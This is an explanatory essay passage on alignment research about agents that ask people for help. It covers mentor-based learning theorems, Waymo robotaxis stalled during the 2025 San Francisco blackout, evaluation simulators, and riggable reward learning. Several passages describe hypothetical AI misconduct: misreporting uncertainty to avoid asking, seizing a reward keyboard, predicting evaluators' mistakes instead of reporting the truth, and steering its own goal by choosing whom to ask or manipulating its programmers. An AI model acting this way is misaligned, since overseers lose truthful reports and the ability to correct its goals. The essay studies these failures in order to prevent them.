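Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor answers before the program has to act. If the answer is late, the program needs a default action. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor that can act or do nothing. Doing nothing always scores 0, while acting can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting is worthwhile, so it should never act. Even this limited result assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for the dosing program.

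The mentor also has to be competent, because the theorems limit only the risk that the program adds. A doctor with a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe per patient has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 100,000 patients, and a program that matched this record would still count as a success. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

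Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, whereas people make random slips. In the interval algorithm, a single slip sets the dose for everyone in that interval, and after each split the half containing the slip keeps the wrong answer. But having the mentor choose actions is probably safer than having them watch for bad ones. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident.

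A meaningful measure of distance is harder to find. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The program needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant situation it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know how to describe a situation in full. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

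The learner may ask too many early questions for many uses. In the second paper, the share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving that share takes 16 times as many steps with one measurement (n = 1), and about 4 million times as many with ten (n = 10). Recorded decisions by the mentor could replace many of the early questions, but Plaut and colleagues leave this to future work.

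### When the doubt is about the goal

The assumption about distance is the first of these to fail when the agent is unsure what it should achieve rather than what is dangerous. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. If the distance measure gave the vase little weight, the scene would look familiar and the robot wouldn't ask for help. The image-based detector that Trinh and colleagues tested in CoinRun had much the same trouble when the coin was in a new place.

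The dosing program could fail in the same way. Two patients may have the same blood measurement, but one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to be comfortable. The program treats them as the same patient, so it won't ask about the second unless its developers included patients' wishes in the description.

The mentor also has to do more when the goal is in doubt. A cautious doctor can teach a program to avoid overdoses whatever each patient wants. But if the doctor always tries to prolong life, the program will learn to do the same, even for patients who would rather be comfortable. This isn't an error under the theorems, which compare the program only with the mentor.

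Waiting for an answer can also become harder, since a delay that is harmless under one goal may do harm under another. The number of questions is a problem too, because a query in these models returns an action, not a goal, and the answer applies only to similar situations. In the ACE experiment, by contrast, a person chose once between two reward functions, and that answer applied to every level. If the agent already has a short list of candidate goals, asking which one is right can require far fewer questions than asking what to do in each new kind of situation.

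These methods also depend on the agent reporting its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goal might misreport it to avoid asking. He therefore proposes using the approach during training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its goal and so has a reason to ask.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimism could help with doubts about the goal because it doesn't depend on distance. Suppose operators type the agent's reward at a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward will be whatever number someone types, and another predicts that it will reflect how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the agent's whole history. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone, because the second model predicts a low reward for seizing it. Cohen and Hutter argue this informally and don't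 prove it, and the argument works only if β is high enough for the agent to consider the second model.

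## Robotaxis that stopped to wait for an answer

Plaut and colleagues' theorems assume that the mentor answers at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis had to wait for answers while stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes ask remote assistance staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it stood still until somebody replied. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff don't drive the cars. They answer specific questions, and the car can reject their advice. The ambiguity that day was about the right action, not about a learned reward or a choice between goals. But an agent that has asked which goal was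 meant has the same practical problem, because it has to do something until the answer arrives.

### The evening of the blackout

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals had failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

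Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the four-way-stop rule usually worked. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is roughly the number of stops, not cars.

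SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at the substation and at a second fire, and one public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

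People trying to get the stopped cars moved also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

### Explanations, criticism and new rules

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge for its fleet. But Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, points out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California loses power all the time.

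Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The timeline partly supports his view, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 pm.

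In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses more on what a car does while it waits. Smith argues that a car deserves the label "level 4", meaning that it needs no human driver as a fallback, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe resting state. A car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only level 3.

Smith considered several possible causes before Waymo gave its explanation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog fits a poor system, but it would also fit a good system with too few staff. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the response times, which would help distinguish the two. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests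 in the order they arrive may not free any of these cars, because the first to get an answer could be stuck behind one that is still waiting.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they need to send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for poor communication and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

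In April 2026, after the stoppages, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The 30-second limit doesn't cover requests from the cars. Regulators' main decisions so far contain no finding on what caused the stoppages.

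In August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area. Commission staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions and accepted its reply as responsive. A San Diego transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting to the expansion, but the staff ruled its objections outside the scope of their review. By then, Waymo cars had been involved in more gridlock, on 4 July, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor wanted statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

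### How a small surge becomes a long delay

Waymo's published figures are too sparse to reconstruct its backlog, but a simple model shows how quickly delays can grow. Suppose one reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour on average. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to answer than others. In the standard model of such a queue,

average time to an answer, in hours = 1 / (60 − requests arriving per hour)

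With 30 requests an hour, the average delay is 2 minutes, including the minute or so that the reviewer spends on the request. With 57 an hour, it is 20 minutes. The reviewer can still keep up, but has so little spare time that a chance cluster of requests takes hours to clear. With 60 or more an hour, the average delay keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

A delay can also outlast the surge that caused it. If 120 requests arrive in one hour, about 60 are left over at the end. Even if arrivals then drop to 30 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 30 requests an hour and takes another two hours to clear.

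A larger team copes much better with chance clusters of requests. Ten such reviewers sharing 570 requests an hour are as busy as the single reviewer with 57, but cars wait under 3 minutes for an answer on average, because a cluster rarely occupies all ten reviewers for long. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, which could be plenty on an ordinary day. Sharing the work doesn't help when a single event makes hundreds of cars send requests at the same time, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many staff an emergency requires.

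But requests with the same cause may also have the same answer. If 200 cars send requests about dark signals during the same blackout, a person could answer most of them by confirming once that the power is out. Marking a region as blacked out works roughly this way, and one person's choice in the ACE experiment similarly applied to every CoinRun level. A mistake would then affect every car in the region, though. Cars would also still need to recognise exceptions, such as the San Francisco intersections where police officers were directing traffic by hand.

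### When waiting loses to the compromise

In the earlier payoff table, a reliable answer that comes at once raises the score from 7, for the compromise C, to 10. Now suppose each minute of waiting costs 0.5 points, leaving aside the cost of interrupting the person who answers. An agent that waits t minutes scores

10 − 0.5 × t

This equals 7 when t is 6, so waiting more than 6 minutes is worse than taking the compromise at once. The table combines this result with the queue.

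| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Average score from asking and waiting | Score from the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 9 | 7 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 7 | 7 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 0 | 7 |

As the reviewer gets busier, the same question goes from well worth asking to much worse than not asking, even though the answer is perfectly reliable. An agent that doesn't know the length of the queue when it decides whether to ask can't tell these cases apart.

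Once the agent has started waiting, its decision should depend only on the time remaining. If it has waited 5 minutes and the answer is a minute away, it should stay, because waiting adds 9.5 points and the compromise adds 7. If the answer is still 10 minutes away, it should take the compromise immediately. Agents could make this choice if the system told them their expected wait, and each agent that left the queue would shorten the wait for those behind it.

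Agents that consider only their own delay will ask too often. At 50 requests an hour, an agent that sends one more waits about 6 minutes and adds about 30 minutes to the other agents' combined wait. The agent that asks gains nothing on average, and the others lose 15 points in total. If all the agents have the payoffs in the table, their combined score is highest when they send about 35 requests an hour and take the compromise in the remaining cases.

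How long to wait also depends on the quality of the compromise. If C scored only 2, waiting would be better for up to 16 minutes. For a robotaxi, the compromise might be to turn off the main road and park, or to cross slowly under the four-way-stop rule without confirmation. Crossing could cause a crash if the car has misread the situation, and avoiding a severe enough crash would justify a very long wait. Even if developers can't make the answers faster, they can reduce the need to wait by giving the agent a better compromise.

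### When doing nothing is safe

Doing nothing is a safe default if the situation won't change much while the agent waits and nobody needs the space or equipment it is occupying. A parked taxi usually meets these conditions, but a taxi stopped in an intersection doesn't, and neither does the hospital program when a patient needs one of the two doses.

The number of agents that stop matters too. Drivers can usually get round one stationary car. But a San Francisco resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his driver had to swerve between them. A developer who tests each car separately could conclude that stopping is safe and miss what happens when dozens stop in the same neighbourhood.

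Research on side effects has tried to define inaction precisely. The usual aim is to penalise an agent for changes that its task doesn't require, so the designer has to decide what to compare the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues discuss several such baselines in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018):

- One baseline is the world as it was at the start. The agent then has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as a diner eating sushi from a conveyor belt.
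- Another is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the agent can lower its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current situation. This removes both of these bad incentives. Other people's actions happen in either case, and once the vase is safe, putting it back counts as a new change.

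Stepwise inaction has known failures of its own. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will later blow a vase over if the door stays open. A comparison that covers only the next moment misses the broken vase. Designers can fix this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing more, and the agent then incurs a penalty for opening the door. But once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase, which counts as a change from that baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close it and may even incur a penalty for doing so.

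The baseline also works badly where inaction is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would soon lead to a crash. The agent may therefore incur no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because doing nothing would have wrecked the car anyway.

A robotaxi waiting in an intersection shows the opposite problem. Staying still is the baseline, so its penalty is zero however much traffic builds up behind the car, even if that traffic includes an ambulance. The penalty would discourage the car from making unwanted changes but give it no reason to get out of the way.

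### Off limits until someone gives permission

Another approach is to define safety by what the user has allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent may change a feature only if the user has explicitly permitted it, so it treats every feature it is unsure about as off limits. It starts from the best plan within these limits and can then ask whether particular side effects are acceptable.

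Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building. Suppose the robot can reach the switch in 20 steps without changing anything, in 12 if it may open a closed door, or in 8 if it may dirty the carpet. It has time to ask about either the door or the carpet, but not both, and it doesn't know how likely each answer is. The minimax-regret rule picks the question with the smallest worst-case loss compared with a robot that knew all the permissions.

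If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door is fine. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of 12, a loss of 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits but the carpet is fine, and the robot takes 20 steps instead of 8, a loss of 12. So it should ask about the carpet.

This is a better default than standing still, because the robot can set off on the 20-step route if no answer comes. It loses some efficiency if the answer is late, but a missing answer doesn't lead it to damage anything on the list. The method also limits questions to those that could improve the plan, so the robot wouldn't ask about a vase in a room that none of its useful routes pass through.

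The protection covers only features in the agent's description of the world. An agent can't ask permission to cause an effect it doesn't know about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that pushes a box across a rug and dirties the rug because its model leaves out this effect. The paper therefore looks at ways for such an agent to learn from a user's feedback.

Sometimes every available plan might change something forbidden. If a car might be forbidden to block a lane that emergency vehicles need, then stopping there to ask may already break the rule, while moving off might put a pedestrian at risk. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method for agents that know of no safe plan. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.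 It still has to wait for the answers, so it would be much better for a car to ask before entering the intersection.

### Work that can go ahead in the meantime

An agent can often make progress before it knows which goal was meant. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues describe a kitchen assistant that has to make a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants, and the person isn't available to answer yet. Every recipe needs the same dough, so the assistant makes the dough first and asks about the filling later. An agent that had to learn the whole goal before acting would do nothing until the person came back.

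If making the dough takes 15 minutes and the answer about the filling arrives within that time, the agent loses no time waiting for it. In the payoff example, the value of information stays at its full 3 points, whereas stopping to wait 15 minutes would have subtracted 7.5. So when the person can reply at any time, the agent has reason to send the question early and keep working instead of asking once the dough is ready.

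The language agent preparing a quarterly report could do something similar. If it doesn't know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters, it can add up the sales for each month, since monthly totals can usually be grouped either way. But these steps are safe only if the list of candidate goals includes the one the person meant, and the dough is wasted if they wanted a gluten-free pie or a cake.

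When the candidates have no useful steps in common, the agent may be able to start on one and undo it later if necessary. A ticket-buying program could reserve a refundable seat for Alice while it waits to hear about red-eye flights. In the payoff example, suppose the agent starts on A and can switch to B for a total penalty of 2, including the lost time. It scores 10 if R1 was right and 8 if R2 was, or 9 on average. This beats the compromise, and it beats standing still if the answer takes more than 2 minutes.

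The penalty for switching may rise while the agent waits. A refundable ticket eventually stops being refundable, and a draft becomes harder to withdraw once a colleague has used its figures. The agent therefore needs to identify when its work will stop being reversible and decide again at that point what to do. A car usually has several reversible moves before it reaches an intersection, such as taking another street or pulling over, but few once it is in the middle.

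The remaining option is to hand over control, which can be quicker than waiting for advice if a capable person is already there. According to SFMTA, firefighters who find a Waymo in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and can move the car themselves if the company releases control. The second step doesn't work if nobody at the company answers.

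Handing over control also takes up the time of whoever receives it. San Francisco officials complained at the March hearing that first responders had become the default roadside assistance. SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved a stopped car during the blackout, while Waymo knew of two. The fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day, so its crews had little time to spare.

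## Questions that people cannot settle

The robotaxis only had to wait for somebody to answer their questions about dark traffic lights, but other questions would stay open however long an agent waited. Stuart Armstrong asks, for example, what the right extension of "liberty" is. His favourite hard case is a group of people genetically engineered to want servitude strongly, though they don't enjoy it. Ideas of liberty developed among people whom nobody had designed, so respecting their wishes usually meant keeping them out of servitude. For the engineered group, respecting their wishes conflicts with keeping them out of servitude.

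Suppose an agent advising a government must judge whether freeing people against their wishes would respect their liberty. The agent asks an official, who may be unable to answer for any of four reasons.

| Why the official can't answer | A question of this kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are hidden | Would these people want to serve if they had grown up elsewhere? | New observations, or a system that honestly reports what it knows |
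| The case is too complex | How would freeing a million of them change their lives over 20 years? | Smaller questions, better tools, a model of what the official misunderstands |
| The question has no human wording | Does a certain pattern in the AI's model of their brains count as wanting? | A translation of the AI's concepts |
| The official's values don't cover the case | Does liberty mean following their wishes or undoing the engineering? | Reflection, discussion or an agreed way to decide |

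Repeating the question, which helps with careless slips, helps with none of these.

Hidden facts and complexity need different remedies, as two examples from Friedl and colleagues illustrate. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they needed a better instrument to find its exact position, which stayed hidden until Johann Galle used a telescope in 1846. A drone operator may receive all of the drone's laser measurements and still be unable to see the shapes that the drone's software detects in them. More measurements wouldn't help the operator, who needs somebody or something to interpret the ones already sent.

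### When the system knows more than the person asking

If an AI system has the missing knowledge, people would like it to report that knowledge honestly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of training a system to do this, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. A fact is latent if the developers can't observe it directly, so they can't base rewards on it.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the system's best guess, which can still be false. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but wrong. The researchers prove that for a capable enough system with enough information, the honest answers are the true ones. This result seems to support training for honesty by rewarding true answers, though developers can only reward the answers they believe are true.

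If an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and overlooks a timing bug in 30 of them, an honest program that finds every bug matches 970 labels. A program that predicts the engineer's verdict, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, matches all 1,000. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard, even when conditions change, is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because no program can predict them, so reporting the truth may remain the best strategy.

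If the developers remove those 30 pieces of code, the remaining 970 labels are all correct, and both programs match every one. Friedl and colleagues use their general result about ambiguous training to show that even this perfect feedback may produce the simulator if the engineer would make mistakes on other code.

The honest program and the simulator both fit the same data, and querying the engineer makes the problem worse. The two disagree only where the engineer's best guess differs from the honest program's answer, and the engineer also labels those cases, so the label always favours the simulator. In the example of the cow in the desert, one label from the region of disagreement was enough to decide between the candidates because the person labelling it could see the cow.

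The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The system answers with a single value, such as "correct", and not with probabilities.
- In the theorem about learnable mistakes, an answer affects the reward but not the facts the reward depends on, and the best answer varies with the circumstances.
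- In the theorem about perfect feedback, the training method has no preference between systems that perform equally well.

The most obvious solution is for developers to drop the last assumption and look inside the system instead of judging only its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. People can also use knowledge about the situation to settle which goal was meant, as in the measurement-tampering task that Daniels and colleagues described.

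### Working out what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that evaluators will make mistakes and try to model them. They describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some people approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Given what these people believed, a program can infer that they value grasping and reward that instead.

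The method describes behaviour by its features and assumes that

evaluator's score = sum over features of (believed strength × value to the evaluator)

The same formula gives the behaviour's true worth if each feature's actual strength replaces the believed one. A program given the beliefs and the scores can solve for the values, then apply them to the actual strengths.

In one of their examples, a child scores four stories, and the program knows how strongly each feature is present.

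| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Let N be the value of a non-linear plot and M the value of moral lessons. Story 2 gives N + M = 1 and story 4 gives 3N + 2M = 4, so N is 2 and M is −1. Story 1 then gives a value of −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict what the child would think of any mixture of these features.

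The child understood the stories, but Lang and Forré also consider an evaluator who overlooks a security hole in a piece of code. Suppose the evaluator gives this code 3 points for being valid. If the evaluator never notices a hole in any other sample, the scores are consistent with any value being assigned to security holes, including a positive one, so the learned reward may favour insecure code.

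If we add a valid sample with an obvious hole and the evaluator gives it −5, the 8-point difference is the value of the hole, so the first sample is really worth 3 − 8 = −5 too. The evaluator still hasn't found the first hole, and the program only needs the information that the hole is there and that the evaluator missed it.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the samples. If developers have no prior knowledge about the values, this condition is also necessary. The evaluator can therefore misjudge many cases, but must sometimes recognise each kind of problem that matters. When a case is too complex to judge, it makes sense to look for an easier one with the same flaw.

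The hard part is knowing what the evaluator believes. A low score may mean that the evaluator dislikes what the code does or thinks it has a bug, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lang and Forré suggest using a powerful language model's internal features to describe what is really there. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it.

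Learnable mistakes push training towards an evaluation simulator in the first paper, but they make correction possible in the second, because nobody can correct a mistake they can't predict. However, the correction can't supply missing values, so it assumes that the evaluator already has one for every feature.

### Concepts that nobody can put on a screen

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, objected to Armstrong's approach. A developer can show someone a picture of a cow in the desert, but a very capable agent may reason with concepts that are patterns among other patterns and have no picture or name. Byrnes is fairly optimistic that a program could detect when two such concepts no longer coincide, but it is much less clear what the program should then show a person.

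One option is to stop the agent and print out its internal activity for the developers to interpret. Byrnes doubts that they would have the tools or staff to keep up with how often this happened. Alternatively, the agent could use its own intelligence to explain the problem, as people do when they choose words to suit a listener. But then it has to want to find out what the person really wants. Asking was supposed to protect people from an agent with the wrong motives, but this kind of asking works only if the agent already has that motive.

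The agent would also have to extend its idea of asking well to new situations. Byrnes wonders what it would do if its supervisor were drunk, dead or confused, or if its question were leading. No separate safeguard would catch its mistakes in these cases.

Christiano argued in 2017 that approximately right motives might be enough, because an agent that wanted to be helpful would also want to correct its remaining faults. Byrnes doubts this, because an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what it means for a person to want something will use the same wrong idea to judge its corrections.

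John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about translation. In a discussion with Byrnes, he predicted that an AI's new concepts would be the same kind as human ones. Someone from a desert may have no concept of snow but can learn it by seeing some. Sparse autoencoders, which Lang and Forré point to, provide some evidence for this view. These programs turn a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, which suggests that some of the model's concepts have human counterparts. But a translation that covers most of the model's concepts could still miss the one that a question depends on.

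Developers could at least test a translation before relying on it. They could teach a person the new concept with examples, then ask them to predict how it applies to new cases. If the predictions were no better than chance, the person's answer to the real question would mean little.

### Values that don't yet cover the case

Even when a question is clear, people may not yet have an answer to it. Byrnes imagines a stranger who knocks on the door, explains that it is possible to make computer emulations of human minds, and asks for permission to do so. Someone who had never thought about such emulations would have no existing opinion on whether their wellbeing matters. They would form one while answering, perhaps by comparing the emulations with familiar things, reading some philosophy and noticing which thoughts make them care.

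Wentworth replied that an AI could handle such a case without human feelings, as long as it had a good enough model of human reasoning to work out what value people would put on the emulations. But if people could reason their way to several answers, the AI would still have to choose which line of reasoning to follow.

The problem remains even when the questions are factual. Eliciting latent knowledge is appealing partly because a system could answer questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and leave people to judge what to do. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that such answers can't determine how to extend a concept to a very strange situation, because people revise their concepts partly according to what they care about.

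For example, the answer to "Is anyone in the building?" may depend on a moral judgment, even though the question looks factual. If the building contains a computer running an emulated mind, the answer depends on whether the emulation counts as someone, and people may decide that by considering how they ought to treat it. This argument is informal. An agent could partly avoid the problem by describing the computer and letting the people who asked decide whether the emulation counts, provided they could follow the description.

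In the AXRP interview, Armstrong denies that there is a true essence of human values for an AI to discover. He concludes that theory can't guarantee that people's values will extend well to new situations, or that they won't. They have sometimes extended well in the past. The men who wrote that "all men are created equal" didn't intend to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly direct path from that statement to women's suffrage.

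Armstrong also lists several ways an AI could extend people's values. It could rely heavily on their answers, or on what they would say under conditions they consider ideal. It could extend their specific preferences first and then fit these to their general principles, or start from the principles. He expects some of these methods to break down, and thinks we would find out which ones mostly by experiment.

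### Steering the answer by choosing the question

If a person forms an answer while giving it, whoever chooses the question has some influence over the answer. An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may have a reason to use that influence. Suppose a hospital program manages the care of a patient who can no longer speak and never decided between living longer and being comfortable. The program adopts whichever goal a relative names, and it can already predict that the daughter would name longer life and the son comfort.

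| Treatment | Score if the goal is comfort | Score if the goal is longer life |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 9 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 1 | 5 |

If the program calls nobody, it treats the goals as equally likely, and comfort care is best with an average of 5. If it calls the daughter, it adopts her goal and scores 5. If it calls the son, it adopts his and scores 9, so it calls him. It would do so even if he were hard to reach and the delay lowered every score by 2, because 7 is more than 5. Yet it could have given comfort care without the call and scored 2 points more under either goal.

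The program already knew what the son would say, so his answer gave it no information. The earlier formula for value of information would still give the answer a value of 9 − 5 = 4, ignoring the delay. That formula assumes that an answer reveals an existing goal, but the son's answer creates the goal.

Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg analysed this kind of problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They defined two properties that a learning process should have:

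- It is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the probability that it expects, on average, to end up giving each goal. The hospital program's process is riggable, since a call to the son moves comfort from 50% to 100%.
- It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends on a fact about the world that the agent can't change, and answers are only evidence about that fact.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because under Bayes' rule the probabilities after an answer must average to the probability before it. If the agent's probability starts at 50% and an answer is equally likely to move it to 80% or 20%, the average is still 50%.

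An unriggable process isn't always uninfluenceable. Suppose the program knows that the son and daughter would name opposite goals, but not who would name which. Either call then has a 50% chance of making comfort the goal, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the goal still depends on whom the program calls.

If the patient had left a sealed letter, developers could make the process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as whatever the letter asks for. The relatives' answers would then be evidence about the letter, and a program that already knew both answers would have no reason to call them. With no letter and no settled view, the developers have to define the fact themselves. They might define it as what the patient would have said after a standard conversation with a particular doctor. They would have to fix the doctor and the wording in advance, or the program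 could steer the result by choosing them itself.

*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* describes how the problem might grow with an agent's abilities. A surgical robot learns to destroy blue cells, most of which are dyed cancer cells. It notices that its goal could be to destroy either blue cells or cancer cells, so it acts cautiously and asks its programmers. Later it detects biases in their answers, and eventually it can predict and manipulate them. Their feedback then gives it no information, so it is supposed to remain permanently somewhat cautious about which goal is right.

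This caution makes sense because if the robot can predict the answer to every possible wording, each question has zero expected information gain, and by choosing a wording the robot would in effect choose its own goal. But the story only outlines stages and doesn't give an algorithm. It also requires the robot to recognise when it is manipulating someone, and the concept of manipulation may itself not extend clearly to new cases.

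### When people disagree

Suppose an agent asks many people, rather than one, about those engineered to want servitude, and 60% would respect their wishes while 40% would undo the engineering. Under the noisy-choice model, this split would imply a small difference in reward, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That would be right if everyone were nearly indifferent, but badly wrong if both groups held their views firmly.

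Asking the same people twice would help distinguish the two situations. A person's two answers will match about 52% of the time if everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses afresh each time, and almost always if the camps are firm.

An agent that finds people firmly split between two goals can keep both candidate rewards and look for a plan that scores fairly well under each. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of a plan's scores, which ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores.

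| Plan | Score for respecting wishes | Score for preventing servitude | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The sum favours plan A, which one camp would hate, while the product favours plan B. Doubling all the scores in one column doubles both products, so neither camp can gain by scaling up all its scores. But the method needs positive scores and a sensible list of candidates. If an agent divides a budget between two goals, and each goal's score is proportional to its share, the method gives each goal half. If the list contains three versions of one goal and one of the other, the split becomes three-quarters to one-quarter. A mistaken candidate also gets a share, so an agent with the two goals from the happiness example would spend half its budget on videos.

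Postponing the decision works as long as the options stay open. If nobody has yet created people who want servitude, not creating them keeps the question open and sacrifices little. Once they exist, the agent has no neutral default, because it must either leave them in servitude or free them against their wishes, and some people would consider each a serious wrong. The agent should therefore raise the question before anyone takes a step that forces a decision.

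People who disagree about the answer may still agree on who should decide, such as a court, an elected body or an ethics committee. The agent then has a fact to learn, which is what that procedure decides. The agent could still rig the process if it picked the committee, drafted the question or selected the evidence, so other people need to control those steps. That is difficult when only the agent understands the case. If an evaluation simulator wrote the committee's briefing, the briefing would repeat what the members already believed in more polished form.

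The procedure also needs a way to reopen a question. A committee in 1776 would probably have been clearly against votes for women, and later generations would have rejected that answer. They could change the voting rule because nothing done under it had made change impossible. An agent that acts on a committee's answer should prefer plans that a later committee could undo.
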